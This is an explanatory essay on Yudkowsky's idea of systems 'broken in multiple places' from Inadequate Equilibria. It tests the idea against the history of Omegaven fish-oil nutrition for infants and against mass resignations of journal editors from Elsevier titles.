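# Systems broken in multiple places: Yudkowsky's account of failures that no single actor can repair

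## What it means for a system to be broken in multiple places

A system is broken in multiple places when two or more of its parts fail at once, so that repairing only one of them does not improve the result. The phrase comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017), a book about when a person can reasonably expect to know or do better than established institutions. Yudkowsky, a decision theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that the answer depends on how the institution goes wrong.

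Yudkowsky sorts the causes of failure into three groups in a chapter called "Moloch's Toolbox", and admits that the sorting is somewhat arbitrary. Moloch is a Carthaginian demon in a poem by Allen Ginsberg. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander had borrowed the name in an earlier essay for outcomes that everybody hates and nobody chose.

One kind of failure Yudkowsky describes is that the people who make a decision do not benefit from making it well. His example is the Bank of Japan, which in his view kept too little money in circulation for years and cost the country trillions of dollars. In *Book Review*, on his blog Slate Star Codex, Alexander illustrates the central bankers' incentives with invented numbers. Tight money is the respectable policy, so a banker who keeps it tight scores 10 if the economy booms and 0 if it collapses. A banker who loosens scores 10 in a boom but minus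 10 in a collapse. If tight money brings a boom half the time, the banker gains by loosening only if loosening would bring a boom more than 75% of the time. The banker would therefore lose by loosening even if it raised the chance of a boom from 50% to 70%, which would be good for Japan.

Another cause is that people who know something cannot pass it on credibly. Sellers of both good and bad used cars say their cars are good, so a buyer who cannot tell them apart offers $8,000 for a good car worth $10,000. Some honest owners then withdraw, the cars still on sale are worse on average, and the next offer is lower. Someone with a true warning, such as a doctor who knows that a standard intravenous feed is harming infants, faces the same disbelief because so many other people are demanding attention for their own causes.

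Yudkowsky gives the most weight to the remaining cause, a system broken in multiple places. No single actor can improve such a system, although in principle some coordinated action could move it to a new stable state.

### Efficient, inexploitable, adequate

The book relies mainly on three terms that are easy to confuse. A price is efficient, relative to some observer, when that observer cannot predict its average change. Microsoft's share price may jump or fall tomorrow, but an ordinary investor cannot predict the net direction, because thousands of better-informed people would already have traded on any predictable change.

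A market is inexploitable when an outsider who sees an error cannot profit by correcting it. Yudkowsky imagines a town with 10,000 houses for sale and 20,000 buyers who are sure that prices can only rise. Fund managers who expect a crash cannot borrow a house, sell it and buy it back later, as they could with an overpriced share. The optimists keep bidding against each other and the sceptics can only decline to buy, so the price stays wrong even though many people know it is.

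A part of society is adequate at a given rate of results per dollar if people have already made the obvious improvements available at that rate. For example, it is adequate at saving 10,000 lives for $100,000 if nobody can point to a neglected way of doing so. The rate matters because a health system might have used up every chance to save a life for ten dollars and still be ignoring many chances to save one for a thousand.

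Yudkowsky thinks systems are often inexploitable for money yet badly inadequate at saving lives. He describes a newcomer who notices that a system meant to cook omelettes cooks terrible ones, and who expects to take over by cooking better ones. The newcomer fails because everyone inside is competing hard over something else. Researchers have no spare hours, journals have no spare pages and grantmakers have no spare money. For a brief period after the Second World War, he says, American research funding grew faster than universities could train scientists, and scientists could pursue ideas they liked. That slack disappeared as more scientists arrived.

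### Better and worse equilibria

A Nash equilibrium is a situation in which no participant can do better by changing only their own behaviour. Yudkowsky's example is Craigslist, a website for classified advertisements. He calls it a two-factor market (economists say "two-sided") because sellers go where the buyers are and buyers go where the sellers are. He then imagines a better site, Danslist. Suppose a buyer and a seller each gain 2 when they meet on Craigslist, 3 when they meet on Danslist, and nothing when they are on different sites. Once both are on the same site, neither will switch alone, because their gain would fall to 0 from 3 on Danslist or from 2 on Craigslist. Both situations are therefore Nash equilibria, but Craigslist is what Yudkowsky calls an inferior equilibrium, meaning one that is worse for everyone than another equilibrium they could be in.

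The prisoner's dilemma is similar, but its players need enforcement to stay at the better outcome, while users who had all moved to Danslist would need none. Suppose two players get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. A player gets more by defecting whatever the other does (5 against 3, or 1 against 0), so without enforcement both defect and get 1, though both would prefer 3 each.

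Beliefs about other people's beliefs can be enough to sustain an inferior equilibrium. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, venture capitalists have heard that the best founders have red hair. A start-up needs several rounds of funding and fails if it misses one. An early investor who finds the hair theory absurd still has to ask whether later investors will back a blonde founder, and if they probably won't, it makes sense not to invest. Every investor could privately think the theory is nonsense. Outsiders see that blonde founders don't get funded, which confirms the impression that everybody else believes it.

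Economists had already developed most of these ideas, as Yudkowsky acknowledges. Macroeconomists use "coordination failure" for an economy that has settled into the worse of several equilibria. For example, a firm that expects a recession lays off staff, other firms lose those customers and lay off their own staff, and the recession follows. In development economics, Paul Rosenstein-Rodan argued in 1943 that one new shoe factory in a poor country would fail because its workers would spend only a little of their pay on shoes, but that many industries started together would provide each other's customers. Later writers called this the "big push". Yudkowsky claims mainly the vocabulary as his own. He knew of no established names for inexploitability, adequacy or an inferior equilibrium, though game theorists use "Pareto-dominated" equilibrium to mean much the same as the last. He uses this vocabulary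 to ask when an amateur can out-think an institution, and that use is more unusual than any of the individual ideas.

### The researchers and the grantmakers

Chapter 2 of the book uses a toy model of academic research to explain why two breakages are much worse than one. In the model, a project goes ahead only if some researcher wants to do it and some grantmaker wants to fund it.

Researchers in the model want citations. Enough of them are ambitious that somebody is virtually certain to take on any clearly visible project that yields two citations per workday, say 80 citations for 40 days' work. The average paper yields far less and might bring in ten citations for a year of work.

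Suppose first that the grantmakers are benevolent and will fund anything that yields at least one QALY (quality-adjusted life-year, a year of life weighted for health) per $100. A project now has to satisfy both the grantmakers and the researchers, so one that would yield 1,000 QALYs per dollar but few citations goes undone. A single researcher who cares about lives and will accept fewer citations can fix this by taking the project, since the grantmakers will fund it. The field is then adequate at 1,000 QALYs per dollar. A second such researcher can take the next most neglected project, at perhaps 500 QALYs per dollar, and so on.

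Now suppose that the grantmakers want prestige. Yudkowsky measures it in microHawkings, millionths of an association with Stephen Hawking, and assumes that somebody will fund any project offering 20 of them per dollar. That prices a full association with Hawking at $50,000. Write *c* for a project's citations per workday, *h* for its microHawkings per dollar and *q* for its QALYs per dollar. The rule for what happens is roughly

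*c* ≥ 2 and *h* ≥ 20,

and *q* appears nowhere in it. Take a project with *q* = 100 that is dull on both other counts. An altruistic researcher will overlook the low *c*, but then no grantmaker will overlook the low *h*. An altruistic grantmaker will overlook the low *h*, but then no qualified researcher will do the work. One altruist in the right place can often cure one systemic problem, Yudkowsky concludes, but "Two systemic problems are another matter entirely."

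He grants that the argument is incomplete, chiefly because academia matches researchers to funders poorly, which also helps to keep the two altruists apart. If one researcher in a hundred and one grantmaker in a hundred were altruists, and they paired off at random, one pair in ten thousand would do the project. But people can search for each other, and once an altruistic researcher and an altruistic grantmaker have met, they can go ahead without anyone else's agreement. So this system needs two people to act together, whereas Danslist needs many.

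### Two ideas under one name

In his list of causes, Yudkowsky treats "broken in multiple places" and "stuck in an inferior equilibrium" as two names for the same thing, but his own model of research does not fit that.

If every researcher and every grantmaker switched on the same day to choosing projects by lives saved, the researchers would have fewer citations and the grantmakers less prestige, which are the only things they want in the model. By their own standards they would all be worse off. Any researcher who could find a well-cited topic and a prestige-minded funder would switch back, and so would any grantmaker who had the chance. The better state is therefore not a Nash equilibrium, and the existing one is not an inferior equilibrium. It isn't a prisoner's dilemma either, because the players in a prisoner's dilemma prefer the outcome they fail to reach, while here the people who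 would prefer it are patients, who are not players. The model describes two groups of decision-makers who do not benefit from deciding well, and a project needs the consent of both.

Whether the parts of a broken system have to change together is a separate question from whether the new arrangement, once everybody has reached it, would hold without further effort. On Danslist, the answer to both is yes. In the research model, the parts have to change together, but the change does not hold unless somebody keeps paying for it or the people themselves want different things.

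If the better state is stable, a reformer has to arrange joint action only once, perhaps with an assurance contract, a pledge that binds only if enough other people make it. If the better state is not stable, a pledge can move everyone there, but they will then drift back, so the reformer needs rules, money or altruists indefinitely.

Yudkowsky could reply that the model assumes too narrow a set of motives. He writes elsewhere in the chapter that people inside such systems remember their original purposes wistfully, and that he cares most about cases where many of them would prefer the better result. Prestige also depends on what other people admire. If a whole field came to admire lives saved, a researcher who went back to chasing citations might lose standing, and the new state would hold. That may well be true of some fields, but it is an extra assumption about where prestige comes from,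 and it needs to be checked in each case.

### What a missing fix is evidence of

Yudkowsky uses this mechanism in a larger argument about how competent civilization is. Anyone who thinks they have spotted a large, easy improvement will hear that somebody would already have made it if it were real. Slate Star Codex gives the standard illustration, that a $20 bill that has lain on the floor of Grand Central Station for a week is probably not a $20 bill. This is a good objection when one person could make the improvement alone, but if several people have to act at once, thousands of capable people can leave a real improvement unmade.

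A made-up example shows how much this matters. Suppose that in an adequate field, a real problem goes unfixed only one time in twenty, while an imaginary problem never gets a fix. Someone who starts at even odds and finds no fix should then think it twenty to one that the problem is imaginary. If real problems in the field go unfixed nine times in ten, finding no fix moves the odds only to ten to nine, so it is very weak evidence that the problem is imaginary.

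Yudkowsky relies on two episodes in which he thinks he beat the experts, and other people have since examined both. One concerns the Bank of Japan, which began creating money on a large scale in 2013. He wrote that Japan's real output had been falling and that it grew by 2.3% immediately afterwards. Barnett (2023), in *Noting an error in Inadequate Equilibria*, compared this with official figures and found growth of about 2.0% that year, no earlier decline apart from the Great Recession, and no clear change of trend afterwards. Inflation did not settle at the Bank's 2% target either, at least until 2022. Barnett does not say that the Bank was wrong to create the money. The advice to do so may have been sound, but the growth figures do not provide the vindication that Yudkowsky's argument depends on.

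The other episode concerns seasonal affective disorder, a depression that returns each winter. Yudkowsky's wife had it, and the standard treatment, half an hour a day in front of a 10,000-lux light box, had not worked. He searched for studies of much stronger light, found none, and hung about 130 bright LED bulbs around their two-bedroom apartment. Her symptoms mostly went away. He estimated that a treatment like this might help 3% of Americans at about $1,000 each, which raised the question of why nobody was selling it. He supposed that researchers got no reward for trying odd treatments, and he did not try to interest them in his. But he could try it at home without the approval of a grant committee, journal or regulator, which is why one person can sometimes solve a problem at home that medicine as a whole neglects.

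Yudkowsky knew that one patient with no comparison group is weak evidence. *100,000 lumens to treat seasonal affective disorder* (Sandkühler, Brochhagen and colleagues, 2022) reports a randomized trial of the idea. According to a later review, *The Role of Water-Soluble Vitamins and Vitamin D in Prevention and Treatment*, the 62 participants spent either six hours a day in a very bright room at home or half an hour a day with an ordinary light box, the standard treatment, and both groups improved by similar amounts. This leaves open Yudkowsky's narrower claim, which was about people whom the light box had already failed to help. The researchers took the idea from his book and, partly with his help, got funding from effective altruists, people who try to do the most good per dollar. This fits the chapter 2 model, which requires an unusual researcher to meet an unusual funder.

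People can attribute too many failures to this mechanism. *Review of "Inadequate Equilibria," by Eliezer Yudkowsky* calls the book a gem, but Aaronson estimates in it that in about two thirds of his own battles with bureaucracy, one identifiable person could have solved the problem alone, with no downside for anyone, and chose not to. This is one computer scientist's recollection, and it concerns the sort of obstacle an individual applicant faces. Problems that last for decades while many people try to fix them may well be different, if only because obstinate officials retire. Still, his estimate is a reason to check whether one person has the authority to fix a problem before using game theory to explain it.

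In chapter 4, Yudkowsky similarly warns that a person who finds inadequacy everywhere might as well be blind, because every institution has something wrong with it and anybody who wants to dismiss one can find a broken part. He made this mistake himself with the Higgs boson. After experiments had ruled out 90% of its possible masses, he bet $25 at even odds that physicists would never find it, because polemics against string theory had persuaded him that the field was unsound. They found it in the remaining 10%. He recommends making such bets and keeping one's ambitions in proportion. In his view, a person might substantially advance a field's knowledge twice in a lifetime, with years of work, though most people never do. A person might assemble a better solution for themselves from what dissenting experts already know once a year. Picking the right side in an existing dispute between experts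 is much easier than either.

In his Slate Star Codex review, Alexander argues that Yudkowsky trusts readers' own judgement too much. He wants a fuller treatment of the outside view, the habit of judging a case by how similar judgements have turned out. His father used to come home from time-share presentations convinced that he should buy. The family would remind him that everyone who bought one regretted it, and he never did buy, though the offer still sounded wonderful to him. Alexander accepts that the habit can go wrong, since about half of Americans believe in creation and that is no reason to give evolution a 50% chance of being true. But Yudkowsky had asked to see great deeds from the people who practise this kind of modesty, and Alexander answers that its benefits are the mistakes they avoid.

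The objection limits how anyone can use the mechanism but does not refute it. If researchers and funders would have ignored a good treatment anyway, their silence is no longer a reason to think the treatment is bad, but it isn't a reason to think the treatment is good either. Other people's home-made cures have a poor record, and that still counts when judging whether this one works.

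## Intravenous nutrition for infants: the book's main example and its later repair

Infants with short bowel syndrome have too little working intestine to live on milk, often because surgeons had to remove part of it. Doctors keep them alive with parenteral nutrition, a mixture of nutrients fed into a vein. For decades the fat in the American mixture came from soybean oil, and many of the infants developed liver disease. A German company, Fresenius, sold a fish-oil fat called Omegaven in Europe, but the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not approved it. Yudkowsky made this case the main example in "Moloch's Toolbox".

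He cites figures showing that about a thousand American infants are born with short bowel syndrome each year and that two thirds of them develop the liver disease. He thinks this happens because the people who designed the mixture treated fat as a single nutrient. Soybean oil is rich in omega-6 fats and has little omega-3, and omega-6 interferes with the body's production of the omega-3 fat it needs most. Researchers also suspect phytosterols, plant compounds that are present in soybean oil but almost absent from fish oil. *Nutrition in Necrotizing Enterocolitis and Following Intestinal Resection* links them to liver inflammation. In *Details Of The Infant Fish Oil Story* (2021), Alexander writes that he could not find out whether soybean oil causes the damage or fish oil prevents it.

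### The book's chain of broken parts

The chapter is a dialogue in which a visitor from a better-run planet keeps asking why nobody saves the babies, and Cecie, a cynical economist, each time explains what stops people.

She begins with research. There were a few dozen small studies, and a large one might have settled the matter. But whoever ran it would have earned little credit, because journals and universities reward discoveries more than confirmations. The statistical methods journals expect also make it hard to combine small studies into one result that everybody accepts.

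Even if somebody ran the large study, many doctors would not learn of its results. Doctors have to diagnose, plan treatments, carry them out, teach, and often run a business, so few can follow the research on one kind of infant feeding. Licensing rules prevent anyone from replacing them with teams of narrower specialists. Hospitals would not attract more patients by switching to a better formula, because most publish no figures on how well their patients do. The first hospital to publish its death rate would only alarm patients, who would have no other hospital's rate to compare it with.

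The next problem is the FDA. Cecie says that a doctor who used an unapproved formula would lose their job, and a hospital that kept the doctor on would face a lawsuit. A new company could try to get the formula approved, but it would need several rounds of investment, and investors have become wary of drug development. Cecie thinks the cost and delay of approval are the bigger obstacle.

Voters could in principle demand a different FDA. Most American elections use first-past-the-post voting, in which each voter names one candidate and whoever gets the most votes wins. Cecie imagines a voter, Dennis, who likes Carol best, then Bob, then Alice. If Carol is running third, a vote for her won't affect whether Bob or Alice wins, so Dennis votes for Bob. Carol's other supporters reason the same way, and she stays third. This leaves two parties whose politicians avoid anything journalists would treat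 as a blunder, including talk of changing the voting system.

Cecie therefore advises charitable donors not to rush to fund a large study of Omegaven, because the study by itself would leave all the later parts of the system broken. This advice assumes that those parts would stay broken even when given good evidence, which the book mostly asserts without demonstrating.

The link to voting is especially weak. When another character objects that countries with proportional representation have not solved these problems either, Cecie answers that Europe did at least approve Omegaven. But *The value of private funds for drug research* (2006), Health Business Group's summary of *Wall Street Journal* reports, says that Fresenius sold it there for adults. Alexander writes that nobody in the early 2000s thought the difference between the two oils was interesting. Europe therefore seems to have had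 the product by luck.

### How good the evidence is

The figures in the book come from *Parenteral fish oil improves outcomes in patients with parenteral nutrition-associated liver injury* (2009), by a team at Boston Children's Hospital that included the surgeon Mark Puder. The team gave fish oil to 42 infants with short bowel syndrome who had developed cholestasis (poor bile drainage from the liver) while on soybean oil. Three died and one needed a liver transplant, about 10% of the group. Of 49 infants who received soybean oil, 12 died and six needed transplants, a total of 37%.

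The team did not assign infants to the two oils at random. All 42 infants in the trial got fish oil, and everyone involved knew it. The 49 were a separate comparison group, so they may have been sicker to begin with or had worse care in other respects.

The dose is a more specific worry. *Impact of Parenteral Lipid Emulsion Components on Cholestatic Liver Disease in Neonates* points out that in most studies of this kind, infants on soybean oil got 3 grams per kilogram of body weight per day while those on fish oil got only 1, so the amount of fat differed as well as the type. In 2012, Teitelbaum and colleagues found significantly less cholestasis among children whose soybean oil they had cut from 3 grams to 1. *Nutrition in Necrotizing Enterocolitis and Following Intestinal Resection* reports that later studies found the lower dose did not prevent the disease, though it might slow it.

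A team in Hong Kong tried to distinguish between the two explanations with a randomised, double-blind trial that gave both groups 1.5 grams. It ended early. According to Alexander, the parents worked out what was going on and demanded fish oil, and nobody could bring themselves to refuse.

A reader had sent Alexander a review by Cochrane, an organisation that surveys medical trials, as evidence that fish oil was no better than the older treatments. By his summary, the reviewers found just one weak study in favour of fish oil for this disease and judged the formal evidence poor. A 2025 review, *Pathogenesis and Management of Intestinal Failure-Associated Liver Disease*, is more favourable. It includes a study in which cholestasis cleared up in 75% of infants on fish oil and 6% of those who stayed on soybean oil, though again at unequal doses. The review does not recommend fish oil for patients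 who have no liver disease. *Randomized prospective trial comparing mixed oil versus soybean oil lipid emulsion* (Mundi, Hurt and colleagues, 2026) found no significant difference in liver tests over 12 weeks. But it studied adults with normal livers and tested a mixture of oils, so its result has little bearing on sick infants.

A gap between 75% and 6% is unlikely to be due to chance, and several hospitals have seen large improvements. Switching sick infants to a low dose of fish oil probably saves lives. It is less clear how much of the benefit comes from the oil and how much from the dose. Some of the researchers also have a financial stake in the answer. Puder holds patents on the use of Omegaven for this disease, and his hospital has a licensing agreement with Fresenius, according to the disclosures in *Long-term Fish Oil Lipid Emulsion Use in Children* by Nandivada, Fell and colleagues.

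### From one patient to approval

Alexander retells most of the inside story from a speech by Kathleen Gura, a pharmacist at Boston Children's. In 2002 the hospital had a patient who needed intravenous feeding and was allergic to soy. Gura asked on nutrition mailing lists until somebody who went to European conferences mentioned Omegaven. Within 48 hours the FDA gave permission to import it, and the patient did well. Meanwhile, Puder was feeding mice different mixtures to find out what caused the liver disease. Gura persuaded him to try the Omegaven left over in her office, and the mice that got it did not develop the disease.

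The team sent out nearly 20 grant proposals, and none were funded. Reviewers told them that everyone knew the fats were not to blame. One rejection letter added that Harvard was not the right place to train a pharmacist in research. Departments at their own hospital paid for the work instead.

In 2004 a surgeon, Rusty Jennings, asked them to try the mouse experiment on a newborn named Charlie, who was dying of the liver disease but could not survive without intravenous feeding. Fresenius hesitated but supplied the oil, and Charlie recovered. The hospital went on to treat other infants, at first with the FDA's permission for each one and later under a general research permit.

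Accounts of the first trial differ. Alexander writes that in 2006 the FDA paid for a small randomised trial, which found that fish oil cut deaths by a factor of four. The 2009 paper, which was not a randomised trial, reported roughly the same difference between its two groups, so he may have confused the two studies. Health Business Group says the March of Dimes, an infant health charity, funded a trial in which infants who did badly on one oil could switch to the other.

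Fresenius was harder to persuade than the FDA. It already sold a soybean-oil product in the United States and preferred to launch a newer one it was developing. The disease was also rare. If 200 infants a year needed the drug at $100,000 each, sales would be $20 million a year. Recovering $200 million spent on trials and a launch would then take ten years, even if the drug cost nothing to make. Gura's team started what she called a "media war" to change the company's mind, and Fresenius finally applied for approval in 2012.

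Yudkowsky writes that in 2012 Boston Children's was the only American hospital that could provide the right formula, but Texas Children's (2018) says it had been giving infants Omegaven for more than a decade before approval. University Health, also in Texas, got a permit before approval too, though its pharmacy needed a special veterinary licence to import the oil and the hospital had to cover the cost.

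These permits were for infants who were already ill. The instructions for doctors in the FDA's *Omegaven Intermediate Size Patient Population IND Packet* (2018) required that other treatments had failed and that two consecutive blood tests showed cholestasis. Texas Medical Center's *New drug helps reverse liver damage in preemies* (2018) describes twins at Texas Children's. One qualified at once, but his brother had to wait until he was sicker. Their father still believes that the brother would have been much less ill if he had started the drug when his doctor wanted.

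The good results also made it harder to get better evidence. Boston Children's would not run a larger trial because it expected infants in the soybean group to die. In August 2013 a petition on the White House website, *Fast Track Approval Of The Drug Omagaven* (2013), complained that the FDA would not approve the drug without such a trial. After the Hong Kong trial, the agency agreed to accept a comparison with matched patients from the past.

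The FDA approved Omegaven on 27 July 2018, eight months after Yudkowsky's book appeared. FDA staff explained the decision in AAP News, *FDA OKs first injectable fish oil triglyceride emulsion for parenteral nutrition* (2018). The reviewers had two single-hospital studies comparing infants on fish oil with the records of earlier patients on soybean oil. The design was too weak to show that fish oil was better, or even no worse. The reviewers used the data to check the infants' growth against standard charts, and approved Omegaven as a source of calories and fatty acids for children who already have cholestasis. They noted that nobody had established its safety or effectiveness for preventing cholestasis. A follow-up study was to look for fatty acid deficiency, delayed development and fat accumulating in the lungs.

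Because the problem had not been fixed, Yudkowsky concluded that everyone who could understand it, cared about strangers' lives and was able to start a project must have had something more important to do. When he published this, a repair was under way, but it was slow enough that outsiders could miss it. Gura had been working on the problem for fifteen years, and the application had been with the FDA for about five.

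### The dispute over the FDA

In 2021 Alexander used the case to attack the FDA, and Kevin Drum, a political blogger, checked his account against Gura's speech. Drum found that she complained about funders, journals, other doctors and Fresenius, but hardly at all about the FDA. The agency had allowed the emergency imports, suggested that she apply for a regular research permit, and caught a problem in the company's application that would have limited the product's use. Drum calculated that the approval took six years, starting in 2012, rather than sixteen.

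Alexander had by then corrected several details himself and agreed that FDA staff had behaved well. He objects instead to the rule that everything in medicine is illegal until somebody pays to have it approved. In his reply to Drum, he imagines a board that must approve every news article, a process that takes ten years and costs $100 million. A reporter discovers lead in a city's water. The board's staff are kind to her, help her find a sponsor and eventually approve the story, and she thanks them warmly in a speech, but children have been drinking the water for those ten years.

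The two men hardly disagree about what happened. Drum is right that the FDA did not hold up a good drug for sixteen years, and the permits show that Cecie was wrong to think any doctor who used an unapproved formula would be fired. Alexander is also right that the approval rule made one company's lack of interest matter so much. Without that rule, any hospital could have ordered Omegaven from Germany in 2004.

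Probably few would have, though, because most specialists at the time were sure that the fats had nothing to do with the disease. Changing their minds would have taken evidence, and one purpose of the approval rule is to make somebody pay for it. The rule failed to do even that here, because nobody completed a large randomised trial.

### Repair one part at a time

Most parts of Cecie's chain, including journals, medical training, venture capital and American elections, worked in much the same way in 2018 as in 2002, and the team found ways around them. The team's hospital paid for the research when outside funders refused, much as an altruistic grantmaker would in Yudkowsky's model of academia. The FDA accepted past patients as the comparison group when using a new one seemed unethical.

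The parts of the system also didn't have to change at the same time. After the results in mice, a surgeon had reason to try the oil on a dying infant, and reporters could then use the stories of infants who recovered against Fresenius. Every permit for Omegaven got somebody treated, whereas a person who moves to Danslist alone gains nothing. Because partial repairs improved the result, the system was not broken in multiple places in the strict sense. It had several obstacles that a stubborn team could deal with one at a time.

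Approval came fourteen years after Charlie's treatment. Two thirds of a thousand infants a year is about 670. If the whole difference between 37% and 10% came from the oil, and none of these infants received it, the delay caused about 180 deaths or transplants a year, or some 2,500 in total. The true figure is probably lower, since some infants did get fish oil and the dose may explain part of the difference. Alexander estimates hundreds to thousands of deaths. Funders, doctors and Fresenius could have prevented many of them by acting together in 2004, so coordination would have been very valuable even though it was not necessary for the eventual repair.

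The history partly supports Aaronson's view that one person could often have fixed the problem alone. Douglas Knight, a commenter on Aaronson's review, thought Fresenius's decision not to seek approval was probably the biggest single problem with the infant formula. The company could have applied years earlier without waiting for anyone else. But applying was expensive and the market was small, whereas Aaronson was describing people who could have helped without making anyone worse off.

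Another commenter gave the best reply to Aaronson, arguing that such people are rarer than they look. If officials gain nothing by solving someone's problem, the easiest thing for them is to do nothing. This can't fully explain their behavior, because Aaronson doubts that he or his friends would have been as obstinate in the same job. Even where the reply is right, the official is one of Yudkowsky's decision-makers who do not benefit from deciding well, and someone who can change that official's incentives can still solve the problem alone.

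A change of this kind seems to have reduced central-line infections, which Yudkowsky used as his main medical example before he turned to infant nutrition. A central line is a tube that doctors leave in a large vein. By his figures, these infections killed 60,000 Americans a year and made another 200,000 ill, who cost $50,000 each to treat, or $10 billion a year. A five-item checklist, which included steps as simple as hand-washing, cut infections by at least half, yet for years most hospitals did not enforce it. When he looked again in 2015, hospitals had begun to adopt such precautions and infections had fallen by 43% nationwide.

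In a note, Yudkowsky credits Carl Shulman with pointing out that the Affordable Care Act of 2010 had tied federal payments to hospitals' success in reducing these infections. Yudkowsky accepts that this was probably a factor, though the timing alone doesn't show how large. The federal government pays for so many patients that it could give every hospital a reason to act, and no hospital had to wait for another to go first. Nobody had that kind of leverage over Fresenius, so Gura and her colleagues had to rely on publicity.

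## Scientific journals: a system its users could leave only together

Academic publishing fits Yudkowsky's mechanism better than his main example does. A researcher who abandons a prestigious journal alone helps almost nobody and may damage their own career, whereas Gura's team could help an infant each time they got past one obstacle.

Hiring committees favour candidates who have published in prestigious journals. Researchers therefore send their best work to those journals, which gives the committees good reason to keep looking there. A committee that gave equal weight to obscure journals would, on Yudkowsky's account, end up with less prestigious staff. An editor who demanded two independent replications of every new finding would likewise lose the most striking papers to a rival journal.

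Yudkowsky compares a university degree to entry into a magical tower that admits only clever, conscientious people and takes four years off their lives. Employers start to require proof of entry, so whoever fences off the tower can charge hundreds of thousands of dollars. A cheaper tower fails because the best candidates still choose the famous one.

The owner of a famous journal can charge in the same way, even though unpaid academics do most of the reviewing and editing. Cecie singles out the publisher Elsevier. *Owning What Can Quit* (Cumming, 2026) reports that the scientific and medical division of Elsevier's parent company made an operating profit of £1,035 million on revenue of £2,714 million in 2025, a margin of 38%. Cumming, a finance professor, has edited Elsevier journals and has been in a dispute with the company.

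### Ten researchers and a new journal

Suppose ten researchers all publish in an old journal, and each gets 1 by staying with it. Switching to a new journal gives each switcher 3 if at least seven switch and 0 otherwise. If all ten stay, anyone who switches alone drops from 1 to 0. If all ten switch, anyone who goes back drops from 3 to 1. Both outcomes are therefore Nash equilibria, and staying is the worse one, like Craigslist. No split between the two journals lasts. If fewer than seven have switched, those who switched get 0 and would do better to return. If seven or more have switched, each remaining researcher would gain 2 by following.

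A researcher deciding alone needs at least six of the other nine to switch. If the chance of that is *p*, switching is worth 3*p* on average and staying is worth 1, so the researcher should switch only if *p* is more than one third. If each of the other nine independently has a 50% chance of switching, the chance that at least six do is about 25%, and the researcher should stay. If each has a 60% chance, it is about 48%, and the researcher should switch. All ten could therefore prefer the new journal and still stay because each is slightly too doubtful that the others will switch.

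An assurance contract removes this risk. Each researcher pledges to switch if at least seven people make the pledge. If at least seven do, the pledgers move and get 3 each. If fewer do, nobody moves and they all keep the 1 they had. Someone who stays without pledging gets 1 either way, so pledging can't leave them worse off and may gain them 2.

In Yudkowsky's dialogue, the visitor's planet has a word for this kind of pledge that translates most closely as "Kickstarter", the crowdfunding site that charges backers only if a project reaches its target. The visitor is puzzled that people on Earth use the idea mainly to make video games. But the visitor says a joint move also requires most people to trust whoever proposes it, and to know that the others do too. Otherwise they won't expect anyone to act when the time comes.

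A move to a new journal also depends on people who have not pledged, because hiring committees must value the papers published there. Many business schools and economics departments use ranking lists, and Cumming points out that these lists rate a journal's title, regardless of who edits it. The old journal therefore keeps its rating when the editors leave, while the new one can wait years to get its own.

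An ordinary boycott is riskier than an assurance contract because its signers promise to act even if few others join. In 2012 the mathematician Timothy Gowers started the Cost of Knowledge, a public pledge not to publish in, review for or edit Elsevier journals. According to *No Deal* (2021), some signers who had promised not to publish with Elsevier later published there.

### What happened when editors left together

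Editors are well placed to organise a move because each journal has only a few dozen and they are known in their field. Yudkowsky mentions that a few editorial boards had already resigned and taken their field to a new journal. He thought this was hard to do without established customs or software for it, and that most of Elsevier's prestigious journals had kept their prestige.

*Lingua* ranked third among linguistics journals on Google Scholar when its six editors and 31 board members resigned in October 2015, according to its executive editor, Rooryck, in *Lingua to Glossa*. The editors had asked Elsevier to make the journal free to read without high fees for authors, and Elsevier had refused. They founded *Glossa*, and other linguists joined the move. Von Fintel, in *Lingua Glossa*, urged authors to withdraw their papers from *Lingua* and resubmit them when the new journal opened in January.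 Language Log's *More Zombie Lingua shenanigans* describes others who refused to review for *Lingua* and told its editors why.

*Glossa* has since published more than 1,150 papers, according to *Ten Years of Glossa* (Clemente Vega, 2026). Neither its authors nor its readers pay, because some 340 institutions support its publisher, the Open Library of Humanities. *Lingua* also survived, with a new board. *Checking on the zombies* (von Fintel, 2016) found that all 49 articles *Lingua* had published so far that year had been submitted before the new editor took over. But papers often take many months to appear, so this was weak evidence that submissions had stopped.

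By 2022 the brain imaging journal *NeuroImage* was publishing almost 1,000 papers a year and had an impact factor (roughly, the average number of citations to its recent papers) of 7.4 (Smith, 2023, *Imaging Neuroscience opening editorial*). In April 2023 all 42 editors of *NeuroImage* and a companion journal announced that they were leaving. Elsevier had just refused again to lower the fee it charged authors (The Transmitter, *Imaging journal editors resign over extreme open access fees*). The editors started *Imaging Neuroscience* with MIT Press. In a mass email, Smith asked researchers to submit their work to the new journal and forward the message (*NeuroImage and Imaging Neuroscience*), so recipients had reason to think their colleagues were considering the same move.

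MIT Press had planned for 525 submissions in 2024 and received 878. For 2025 it had planned for 750 and received 865. It gave these figures in The Scholarly Kitchen's *So, Is the Essence of a Journal Portable* (2026), for which both publishers were asked the same questions. Elsevier replied that submissions to *NeuroImage* had fallen at first and then returned to their old level of 2,400 to 3,000 a year, and that the journal published 10% more in 2025 than before the editors left. A reader who counted the journal's articles in OpenAlex, a database of research papers, found fewer in 2025 than in 2022 and a large change in who was writing them.

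| | *NeuroImage*, 2022 | *NeuroImage*, 2025 | *Imaging Neuroscience*, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles | 768 | 671 | 446 |
| Share from the United States | 47% | 29% | 51% |
| Share from China | 15% | 34% | 5% |

By these counts, American researchers published about 360 articles in *NeuroImage* in 2022. In 2025 they published about 195 there and 227 in the new journal. Another reader noted that the old journal's impact factor had fallen to 4.5, though it has since recovered to 5.3. Elsevier preferred to cite another measure, CiteScore, which had hardly changed. But the 2024 CiteScore covers papers from 2021 onwards, and the old editors had handled most of those.

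Linguistics and brain imaging have both split between old and new journals, although no such split can last in the ten-researcher game. This is partly because a new journal can survive on a few hundred good papers a year, so most of a large field can stay behind. Established researchers can also risk going first because they already have jobs. The old journal still has its impact factor, which attracts other authors who need one. The editors had to leave together, but not everybody had to follow them. The new brain-imaging journal charges authors $1,400 a paper, while Elsevier kept *NeuroImage* and its fees.

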